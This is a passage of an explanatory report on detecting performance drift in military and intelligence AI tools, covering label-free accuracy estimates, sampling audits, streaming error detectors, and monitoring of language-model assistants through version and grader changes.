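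### DataEval, a toolkit with military funding

DataEval combines many of these methods in one software package that anyone can download. Its documentation acknowledges funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and other sources are consistent with this. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists a library that evaluates datasets for "similarity, drift, and complexity" and names its developer as ARiA, a research company whose account hosts DataEval's public code. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) as a CDAO-funded suite of AI testing tools, and OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* includes DataEval's shift detector in that suite. The Pentagon has therefore paid for drift-detection software, but none of these sources says whether Maven or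 any other intelligence tool in service uses it.

DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* demonstrates the package on everyday photographs. It uses 5,717 training photographs as the reference set and 5,823 others as the new data, and a neural network turns each photograph into an embedding of 128 numbers. Four detectors compare the two sets: Cramér–von Mises tests, MMD, a classifier and a method based on distances between neighbouring embeddings. None found a difference. With random noise added to the new photographs, all four detected a difference, and the classifier's AUC was 0.998.

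The tutorial then simulates a fault that begins partway through the new photographs, so the first 40% are clean and the rest are noisy. The software divides the photographs into five windows of at least 1,144 each. All four detectors flagged only the last three windows, which correctly located the start of the fault.

Added noise is an easy test, but the classifier's result still depended on the threshold. The threshold was an AUC of 0.55 in the first demonstration, but the tutorial raised the upper limit to 0.65 for the five windows. The first window contained only clean photographs but had an AUC of 0.63, possibly because photographs stored next to each other in the collection tend to be alike. It would have caused a false alarm at the original threshold.

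## Finding out whether accuracy has fallen

A team can use a two-sample test to detect a change in its images, but the test does not show whether its tool has become less accurate. The same change from desert to snow images lowered one detector's accuracy by 24 points and another's by less than one. Accuracy also falls when an armed group gives an old code word a new meaning, even though the messages look the same.

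Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between input drift and lost accuracy as weak. A software fault that wipes out a whole group of data columns may do little harm if the model hardly uses them, while a short delay in updating one important column can do a lot. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi, 2021) reports that common measures of the distance between old and new data, including maximum mean discrepancy, did not give reliable estimates of accuracy.

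Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for lost performance. With M for a measure such as recall, it asks whether

M(before) − M(now) > τ

where τ is the largest loss that users will accept. A team might set τ at ten points of recall. This test needs recent labels, so several researchers have looked for ways to estimate performance without them.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

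*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every kind of shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, a team can calculate accuracy only if it assumes enough about the shift to determine P(Y|X), the right answers for the new inputs.

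The imaginary vehicle detector shows why. In its original desert, it flagged 22% of tiles, and 82% of those flags were right. Suppose it now flags 39%, and tiles have only two possible appearances, one of which it flags. Two explanations fit the images equally well.

| | Label shift: more vehicles have arrived | Covariate shift: more ground has the flagged appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles flagged | 39% | 39% |
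| Tiles with vehicles | 40% | 33% |
| Precision | 92% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 91.3% |

More images would not help, because they would look the same under either explanation. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same argument about models that give a list of possible answers. Any rule that uses only unlabelled data must behave the same way in two situations where those data are identical.

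Leest and colleagues used their music-streaming model to measure how much error a wrong assumption causes. One method, importance weighting, recalculates the model's score on old labelled records but gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. This is correct under covariate shift. The other, optimal transport, matches new records with old ones and assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not, as happens when software garbles the data. The table shows how far each estimate of the F1 score was from the true score, on average.

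| Simulated change | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set half the activity records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, the team would have done better to assume no change than to use any of these methods.

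### Estimates from the model's confidence

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, which is the average probability it gives to its chosen answers. This method assumes that the model is well calibrated on the new data. It would have estimated 90% accuracy for the Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time with 90% confidence.

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that such overestimates are typical under distribution shift. Radar detection resembles intelligence work because operators can seldom verify targets that don't cooperate, and labelling the echoes takes manual checks or evidence from other sources.

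Guillory and colleagues use the change in confidence instead of its level:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence)

If a detector used to be 94% accurate with an average confidence of 97%, and its average confidence has fallen to 90%, its estimated accuracy is now 87%. The method allows for overconfidence but assumes that the amount has not changed.

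Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, counts doubtful answers.

1. Measure the error rate on labelled images that the developers held back from training, for example 6%.
2. Find the confidence level that 6% of those images fall below, for example 0.70.
3. Count how many new images fall below 0.70. If 15% do, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

This assumes that the share of answers below the threshold will keep matching the share that are wrong, though they needn't be the same answers.

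Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets. The figures below are the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. They include results for FMoW, the satellite-image collection described earlier, and for a set of photographs in 26 broad object classes, where the later pictures show subtypes missing from training. "Recalibrated" means that the researchers first adjusted the confidence scores to match accuracy on old data.

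| Method | FMoW, original scores | FMoW, recalibrated | New subtypes, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 33.5 | 12.8 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.9 | 4.5 | 29.3 |
| Disagreement between two models | 5.7 | 5.7 | 29.6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 3.1 | 2.7 | 20.1 |

Thresholded confidence is clearly the best of these methods for FMoW. The last column matters more to an agency whose opponent may introduce a new type of truck, and every method failed badly there. On three other collections with new subtypes, thresholded confidence gave estimates that were off by 10 to 15 points.

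Even an error of 2.7 points is too large when targets are rare. If 2% of tiles contain vehicles, nets that halve the detector's recall lower its overall accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 94.9% to 94.0%. The estimate would have to be several times more precise to show that drop.

Zang and colleagues propose a different estimate of error, based on the distance between the detector's outputs and the share of each class in its training data. They report that it consistently beat earlier methods on a public set of radar measurements. However, a real change in the number of targets also increases that distance. In a simplified version with yes-or-no outputs, if the share of tiles containing vehicles fell from 20% in training to 2%, the detector would flag 6.7% of tiles. The estimated error would be the difference between 20% and 6.7%, or about 13%, while the true error would be 5.1%.

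### Disagreement between models

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises earlier methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose outputs become less trustworthy as the data shift. Its method also draws evidence from a foundation model.

An easier way to estimate the error rate is to train the same kind of model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, and measure how often the two models disagree on new inputs. This works only if disagreement is about as common as error. Zang and colleagues point out that models with the same training data and design may make the same mistakes. For example, if nets hide a truck from both detectors, the two will agree that the tile is empty. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon product reviews, the disagreement estimate was off by 18 points, whereas recalibrated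 average confidence was off by only 2.4.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement to decide when to raise an alarm. Their method, D3M, gives a neural network a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each image. The network's official answer comes from the average of that range.

1. Draw a batch of images, for example 50, from data that the developers held back.
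2. Sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch from the plausible scores. For each set, calculate the share of answers that differ from the official ones, and record the highest share.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to learn how high the figure usually is.
4. Calculate the same figure for each new batch in use, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the level that only 10% of the held-back batches exceeded.

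Once the tool is in use, the method needs neither labels nor the training data, so it would suit a tool on a drone or in a secure facility. It gives a yes-or-no alarm and does not measure how much accuracy the tool has lost.

The method's guarantee covers an idealised version with two classes and right answers that don't change. This version searches all the models that perform about as well as the deployed one on the original data. If none of them disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the old, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the highest rate of disagreement among them is greater on the new data, the method will detect this with high probability, given enough images.

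Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method can fail when one of the alternative models disagrees more on the new data but the greatest disagreement among all of them stays the same or falls. The method then detects the problem about as rarely as it raises false alarms, no matter how many images it receives. They say a more accurate original model makes this less likely.

These guarantees concern disagreement, and the paper's argument that disagreement implies lost accuracy has a gap. The argument requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ limits how far the old and new distributions differ and ε is the model's original error. But κ limits the change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so disagreement cannot rise by more than κ. The condition therefore cannot hold once the data have changed at all. An alarm may simply mean that the new images are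 more ambiguous, even if accuracy has not fallen.

The experiments give better grounds for confidence. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen: heart-disease records from new hospitals, small photographs from a new collection, and the lymph-node images from the *WILDS* hospital test.

| Images or records per batch | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
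|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 records per batch, a test for changes in the model's class scores detected only 46%, 12% and 87%. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data and has to retrain a model for each check. D3M's results for small batches varied widely between runs, which is probably why its heart-disease figure is lower for 20 records than for 10.

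Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model's performance barely fell over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on patients over 85, performance fell sharply and D3M detected the change. The low number of alarms in the first test is the more valuable result, because many methods can detect a large shift but researchers rarely test whether they ignore a harmless one.

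The detection rates are probably higher than an agency could expect. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings partly by how well those settings detected the failures being tested, which an agency can't do for a shift it hasn't yet seen. They also repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-back data, and counted only those runs, though an agency could apply the same filter before deployment.

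Rare targets are again the hardest case. If 2% of tiles contain vehicles, a batch of 200 contains about four such tiles. If nets hid the vehicles in two of them, the disagreement rate could rise by at most one percentage point, and only if the alternative answers differed from the official ones on those tiles.

### Inferring the number of vehicles

If a team assumes pure label shift, in which recall r and the false-alarm rate f stay fixed, it can estimate the new mix of classes from the detector's outputs. The share of tiles that the detector flags, q, is then

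q = πr + (1 − π)f

where π is the share that contain vehicles. Rearranging gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags 6.7% of tiles, then π = (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. With more than two classes, the calculation uses a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class.

When vehicles are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the developers measured that rate on 2,000 empty tiles, the true value could easily be between 4% and 6%. The estimated share of vehicle tiles would be 3.1% at the lower rate and 0.8% at the higher one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for such estimates from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. The interval gets wider as the number of classes grows.

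This kind of confidence interval doesn't account for the assumption being wrong. Suppose the army has doubled its vehicles and put so many under nets that recall has halved. The two situations compare as follows for 10,000 tiles.

| | Error rates unchanged | Vehicles doubled, recall halved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with vehicles | 200 | 400 |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Real vehicle tiles flagged | 180 | 180 |
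| Empty tiles flagged | 490 | 480 |
| Share of all tiles flagged | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| Vehicle tiles missed | 20 | 220 |

In a sample of 10,000 tiles, random variation alone can move the number of flags by about 50 in either direction, so a difference of ten is not evidence of a change. The team would need about half a million independent tiles to tell 6.7% from 6.6% reliably. Even then, a fall in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 4.9% would explain the difference just as well.

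### Checking a random sample

Labels can separate these two situations, but the team has to decide which tiles to check and how many. For a random sample of n items, the usual 95% margin of error on a proportion p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Precision is the easier measure to check. If analysts examine 100 randomly chosen flags and find that 27 are right, precision is 27% with a margin of about 9 points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 840 flags. The sample has to come from all the flags in the period, because analysts who start with the detector's most confident ones will probably find more real vehicles and overestimate precision.

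Measuring recall requires a sample that includes vehicles the detector missed. The obvious method is to label a random sample of all tiles, flagged or not, and calculate what share of the vehicles in it the detector found. The table assumes a recall of about 90%.

| Vehicle tiles in the sample | Margin of error | Tiles to label if 2% have vehicles | Tiles to label if 0.2% have vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
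| 25 | 12 points | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| 100 | 6 points | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 400 | 3 points | 20,000 | 200,000 |

One analyst can label 5,000 tiles in about seven hours, at five seconds a tile. A sample with 100 vehicle tiles is enough to detect a moderate loss of recall. If the team raises an alarm whenever the detector finds 84 or fewer of them, there is about a 4% chance of an alarm when recall is still 90%, and about an 87% chance when recall has fallen to 80%.

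A small error rate among the labellers can badly distort this estimate. Suppose they mistake 1% of the 4,900 empty tiles for vehicles. The sample then appears to contain 149 vehicle tiles instead of 100. The detector has flagged few of the extra 49, so its recall appears to be 62% when it is really 90%. A second analyst can correct these mistakes by reviewing only the 149 tiles labelled as vehicles, rather than all 5,000.

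Teams that already check every flag can save work by sampling only the unflagged tiles. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged tiles would contain about two vehicle tiles in the first situation in the earlier table and about 24 in the second. Checking the sample would take a day or less and could distinguish two situations that half a million unlabelled outputs barely separate. The estimate of recall would still be rough, between 73% and 99% if the team found two vehicle tiles and between 35% and 56% if it found 24.

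The team could also sample more heavily where it expects misses, for example among tiles that scored just below the flagging threshold. It must then weight the results. If it checks one in five borderline tiles and one in 100 of the rest, each missed vehicle found among the borderline tiles counts as five and each one found elsewhere counts as 100. Every tile needs some chance of selection, because a truck under a good camouflage net may score as low as bare ground.

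Like the drift tests, these margins assume independent tiles, so the sample should cover many images.

### When the checks share the detector's blind spots

If analysts examine only flagged tiles, every vehicle they confirm is one that the detector found. A database built from their work would give the detector a recall of 100%, even if the detector had missed most of the vehicles. It would also be a poor test for a new version, whose score would not improve if it found a truck that the old version had missed.

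Reports from other sources can help analysts estimate the detector's recall. If intercepted radio signals reveal 50 vehicles and the detector flagged 30 of them, its recall appears to be 60%. But this estimate is accurate only if the detector is as likely to find those vehicles as any others. Crews who hide their trucks under nets may also keep off the radio. The intercepts would then mostly reveal vehicles that are easier to detect, and the estimate would be too high.

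The labels also have to be independent of the detector's answers. An analyst who sees that the detector marked a tile as empty may look at it less carefully, so it is safer to mix flagged and unflagged tiles and hide the detector's answers until the analyst has labeled them.

When evidence arrives late, scoring each forecast as soon as its outcome is known biases the results. Suppose a tool forecasts whether a province will have serious unrest within six months. A riot in the first week settles the forecast, but the team must wait the full six months to confirm that a province stayed peaceful. If the team scores forecasts as soon as they are settled, the early results will consist entirely of provinces with unrest, and a tool that predicted unrest everywhere would look perfect. The team should therefore score only forecasts whose six months have ended, so its newest results will always describe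 forecasts made at least six months earlier. Leest and colleagues describe similar delays in business, where a bank may not learn that a borrower has defaulted until months after the lending decision.

If the locations of real launchers are secret, a team cleared to know them could test the detector. The team could keep a list of confirmed sites, run each version of the detector on images of those sites and tell the developers only how many it found. The developers would then know whether recall had fallen, but not where the launchers were. They would still have to find the cause of any drop, which is hard without seeing the images.

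### Following errors as they arrive

A team that receives labels steadily can treat its checks as a stream, scoring each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right. An occasional audit compares two periods, whereas a streaming method updates after every check. Rahman and Tabassum list two such methods: the Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, and ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is an older method from industrial quality control.

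CUSUM keeps a running total S of errors in excess of an allowance k:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

Here x is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and the team raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Suppose the normal error rate is 10% and the team wants to detect a rise to 20%. With k = 0.15, each check changes S by an average of −0.05 at the normal rate, so S tends to fall back to zero. At an error rate of 20%, S grows by an average of 0.05 per check, so with h = 5 an alarm takes roughly 100 checks. A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The team can choose h by running the chart on old results from a period when the tool worked. Dolin and colleagues cite a medical study that used CUSUM charts on inputs instead of errors, which requires no labels but detects only data drift.

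The Drift Detection Method tracks the error rate p over all n checks so far, together with its standard deviation:

s = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The method stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the point at which p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p + 2s, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p + 3s. For a baseline error of 10% over 1,000 checks, s is 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the alarm level is 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the warning comes after about 110 more checks and the alarm after about 240. The checks between the warning and the alarm show roughly when the change began and provide recent examples for retraining.

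Because p is an average over the whole history, the method reacts more slowly the longer a tool has worked well. After 10,000 checks at 10%, the same jump would take about 640 checks to trigger an alarm, and a gradual rise can take longer.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", drops old results when they no longer match new ones. It keeps a window of recent checks and compares the error rates of its older and newer parts, trying many ways of dividing the window. If the two rates differ by more than

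√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

it discards the older part. Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of checks in the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the team doesn't have to choose its length. The price is low sensitivity in small samples. With δ at 5% and 500 checks in each part, the error rate has to change by 15 points. With 5,000 in each part, a change of about 5 points is enough. A version that takes account of the variance is usually more sensitive.

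Which errors a team tracks can matter more than which method it uses. If 2% of tiles contain vehicles and nets halve the detector's recall, the error rate over all tiles rises only from 5.1% to 6.0%. With a baseline of 10,000 randomly chosen tiles, the Drift Detection Method would need about 13,000 more to raise an alarm. If the team instead tracks only the tiles that labellers have found to contain vehicles, the error rate rises from 10% to 55%. A CUSUM chart with k = 0.3 and h = 3 would then raise an alarm after about 12 vehicle tiles, and labellers would need to check about 600 randomly chosen tiles to find that many.

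## Monitoring tools built on language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text, and its developers then train it to follow instructions. It produces free text, so there may be no single right answer to compare its summary of a report with, whereas a vehicle detector's answers are either right or wrong. The model also usually belongs to a supplier, who can replace it with a new version, while a vehicle detector changes only when its developers retrain it.

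### Where armed forces and agencies use them

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the intended uses of the ChatGPT version. Much of the portal's use is therefore office work rather than intelligence.

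The CIA plans to give its analysts AI assistants that will help them draft assessments, check findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) gives a two-year timetable for the plan. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas such as translation and data processing. The National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

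Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes in the Maven Smart System, according to Military Times. La Nación's *Es oficial*, which relays BBC interviews, also lists research, analysis and intelligence gathering among Claude's uses. *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a summary of the same BBC report by the small outlet Ubiratã Online, mentions summaries that analysts sent up the chain of command. None of these accounts gives an accuracy figure for these tasks.

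### How a language tool goes out of date

An AI assistant might answer analysts' questions about the army whose vehicles the detector looks for. It would search a store of reports and use a supplier's language model to write the answers. At least five things can change after its developers have tested it.

| Change | Example | Would a comparison of inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training | A new general takes over the northern district | No, if analysts keep asking the same questions |
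| New names and slang | Soldiers invent a nickname for a drone | Yes for a new word, but not for an old word with a new meaning |
| A different mix of work | Analysts submit radio transcripts instead of news articles | Yes |
| A changed document store | An update deletes last year's reports | Only if the team also compares the documents that the search returns |
| A new model version | The supplier replaces the model overnight | No |

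When a tool switches to a new model version, only the model changes. The questions, documents and right answers have the same distribution as the day before, so the switch is not a distribution shift. A two-sample test on the inputs cannot detect it, however many inputs it receives.

### Facts newer than the training data

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. *TiEBe* (2025) tested several models on notable world events and found their accuracy fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, but lower for 2023 to 2025, the period in which their training data ended. Most of the models also declined to answer more often about events in the later period. Declining is better than giving an outdated answer, because the analyst at least knows to look elsewhere. The models were GPT-4o and others of its time, so the exact scores matter little now.

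Some suppliers don't publish a model's training cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *LLMLagBench* by testing the model's knowledge of dated events. They also warn that a model may blend outdated facts into an answer about something else. An analyst who asks the assistant to assess a planned offensive might not notice that the answer is based on a commander who has since been replaced.

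Secure networks can add to the delay. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). If a model's training text ends six months before its release, an 18-month delay leaves it two years out of date when classified use begins.

### Retrieval as a partial remedy

Developers can give a model newer facts through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document store and adds the results to the model's input. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured the benefit using facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported by any of the models' suppliers. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model, correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions (23%). With search results, it scored 92%, and six set-ups of freely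 downloadable models scored between 86% and 95%. The scores with search exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

The remaining errors often occurred when a model relied on the short extracts in search results without opening a page. In one case, Luna confirmed in August that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had replaced him in March. Luna had searched once, opened no pages and cited an old article on PayPal's site. Across all models, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

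Part of that gap could reflect which models skip the pages, since the weakest model also opened them least often. A separate experiment with 50 claims about sport gives stronger evidence. Walters and colleagues counted how often three models accepted an outdated claim when the models had to find the right page themselves and when the page was already in their input.

| Model | Had to find the page | Page already in the input |
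|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Even with the page in its input, qwen3-8b accepted eight outdated claims. Walters and colleagues examined this model's internal calculations on a similar task and found that in failed cases the new answer ranked higher at first, but the old one passed it in the final layers.

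These results are probably better than an intelligence agency could expect. Walters and colleagues always included the right page in the search results, but an agency's store may not contain the new fact, and it can also be out of date. Gemini on GenAI.mil, for example, checks its answers against saved copies of Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, and those copies miss anything that has changed since they were last updated.

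The choice of documents also matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' training cutoffs. One question concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email, a method that became valid only in January 2025. The scores, out of 1, measure legal reasoning and use of the right version of the law.

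| Source of the law | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| The model's training alone | 0.08–0.21 |
| Web search | 0.25–0.67 |
| Curated collection, filtered by date | 0.78–0.88 |

Prior and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which a model applies today's law to an old case. Web search was particularly prone to it. The assistant could similarly name the current commander if an analyst asked who commanded the northern district when a depot exploded two years ago. The date filter avoids both errors by extracting the date of the events from the question and searching only the laws in force on that date. Intelligence agencies would find this harder to copy because laws have start and end dates, while a report that a general commands a district gives only the date when somebody observed it.

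An alternative to retrieval is to continue training the model on new text. This can make the model lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Prior and colleagues describe LexTempus, a system for legal text that leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trainable components when the language of the law shifts. It can adapt only after new laws have appeared in its training data. Their results do not show whether continued training could match retrieval, which they did not test. Each round of training also creates a new model version, which the team has to test.

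### When the supplier changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programs it wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these figures showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, and the test counted programs with those marks as failing to run. The number test contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. A later version of the paper added non-prime numbers and reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

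A change of format can break a tool even if the model's ability hasn't changed. Extra marks that a person can ignore will stop software that runs the model's programs automatically. A team should therefore score format and content separately. Format can also affect content. Luna accepted false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when Walters and colleagues required it to end with a fixed answer line.

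Frequent version changes are now US policy. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set a target of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). This would get new models to users sooner but leave little time for testing.

After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon also planned to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies' models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A team that monitored only the incoming reports would not detect such a change on the day its tool switched models.

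Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that testing a generative model once is not enough because such models "change constantly". That is true of many models that suppliers run and update themselves, but an agency with a fixed copy on its own network can decide when to replace it. Kane and Chaudhry also note that in May the Pentagon raised the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

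The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make unannounced changes rarer, but the memorandum does not define "materially". A supplier might consider new formatting marks trivial even if they cause the agency's software to fail.

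### A monitoring routine

A team responsible for the imaginary assistant could proceed as follows.

1. Pin the version. The team asks the supplier for one exact version of the model and records it along with the standing instructions, the search settings and a dated copy of the document store.
2. Rerun a fixed set of questions whenever any of these changes. A weekly run as well would catch changes that nobody announced.
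3. Add fresh questions every month about recent events, each with the date on which its answer became true.
4. Compare the embeddings of new questions and retrieved documents with those in the reference set, using the two-sample tests described for images.
5. Have people check a random sample of the answers that analysts actually received.

Each question in the fixed set needs its own stored documents and a stated date. Otherwise the right answer may change, or an update to the document store may look like a change in the model. The team should also keep the questions away from the supplier. If the questions enter the training data, the next version may score higher on them without being better at the analysts' questions.

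Fresh questions work best when the team records both the old and the new answer, as Walters and colleagues did. The team can then separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Questions about facts that have not changed serve as a control, because outdated knowledge cannot explain a fall in accuracy on them.

The embeddings must all come from the same embedding model. If the supplier replaces that model, the same sentence will produce different numbers, and the test will report drift in documents that have not changed.

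Reviewers should open the documents the assistant cites. In the study by Walters and colleagues, when models had to name a source, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with only 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. Before reading a summary, reviewers should read the original report and list its main points, because omissions are hard to notice in fluent text.

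### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Suppose the supplier offers a new version and the team runs both versions on its 400 fixed questions. The old version answers 340 correctly (85%) and the new one 324 (81%).

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 308 | 32 |
| Old version wrong | 16 | 44 |

Only the 48 questions on which the versions differ provide evidence of a change. With b for the number that only the old version got right, c for the number that only the new one did, and n for the total, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

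1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 32, c = 16 and n = 400, the margin is 3.4 points, so the new version is between 0.6 and 7.4 points worse, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the 4-point fall. If the team had treated the two sets of questions as unrelated, the margin would have been 5.2 points and the fall would have seemed consistent with chance.

The team should also compare the two versions on groups of questions that it chose in advance. Suppose 50 of the questions involve soldiers' slang, and the old version got 40 of them right but the new one only 28. If 15 were right only in the old version and 3 only in the new one, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of 15 points. On the other 350 questions, it fell by only about 1 point. The new version might then be acceptable for summarising official documents but not for translating intercepted messages.

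Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Running the old version twice shows how many answers change by chance. As with image tiles, the margin of error is valid only if the answers are independent, so the questions should cover many documents.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more questions. If the versions again differ on 12% of the questions, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,150.

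Comparing scores on different sets of questions is even less precise. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine recent models scored 6 to 24 points lower on 56 puzzles posted after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Each difference had a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error. The cause is also uncertain, because the older puzzles may have been in the training data or the newer ones may be harder. A team can avoid differences in question difficulty by running both versions of its model on the same fresh questions.

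### Checking the automated grader

Marking 400 long answers after every update takes people a lot of time, so a team may use another language model as a grader. The grader receives the question, a reference answer and the assistant's answer, and decides whether the assistant was right. If a is the share of answers that are really right, s the share of right answers that the grader passes and w the share of wrong answers that it passes, the reported score is

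as + (1 − a)w

A new version of the grader can change this score even if the assistant has not changed.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 85% | 85% |
| Right answers passed | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong answers passed | 10% | 30% |
| Reported score | 82% | 88% |

The assistant appears about six points better because the new grader is more lenient. If the assistant had become worse in the same month, the lenient grader could have hidden the decline. The team should pin the grader's version too, and never replace the grader and the assistant at the same time.

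It should also keep a file of answers that people have marked as right or wrong, perhaps 100 of each, and rerun the grader on them after every change. The file needs new examples from each version of the assistant, because a later version might write longer or more confident answers, which could lead the grader to pass more of the wrong ones.

A grader has a training cutoff too. If asked to check who runs PayPal without a reference answer, it might mark "Enrique Lores" wrong because its training text named Alex Chriss as chief executive. If the grader and the assistant use the same model, they may share the outdated fact, in which case the grader will pass the assistant's mistake.

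Prior and colleagues checked their grader against the ratings of human experts. Walters and colleagues let a language model approve a citation only if it quoted the supporting passage, and people made or confirmed every adverse decision that needed judgement. This human review protects models from being failed unfairly. Wrong answers that pass are a greater risk for a monitoring team because they conceal a decline, so its reviewers should also grade a random sample of the answers that the grader approved.

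## Responding to drift

The right response to a drift alarm depends on what caused it. Suppose the share of tiles that the vehicle detector flags falls from 6.7% to 5.8%. If vehicles have left the area, the detector needs no repair. If crews have hidden the vehicles under nets, the detector may need new training images. If a satellite is sending blurred images, retraining would only adapt the detector to a fault that engineers could fix. Guan and colleagues liken correcting every loss of performance in the same way to treating a patient without a diagnosis.

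### Finding the cause

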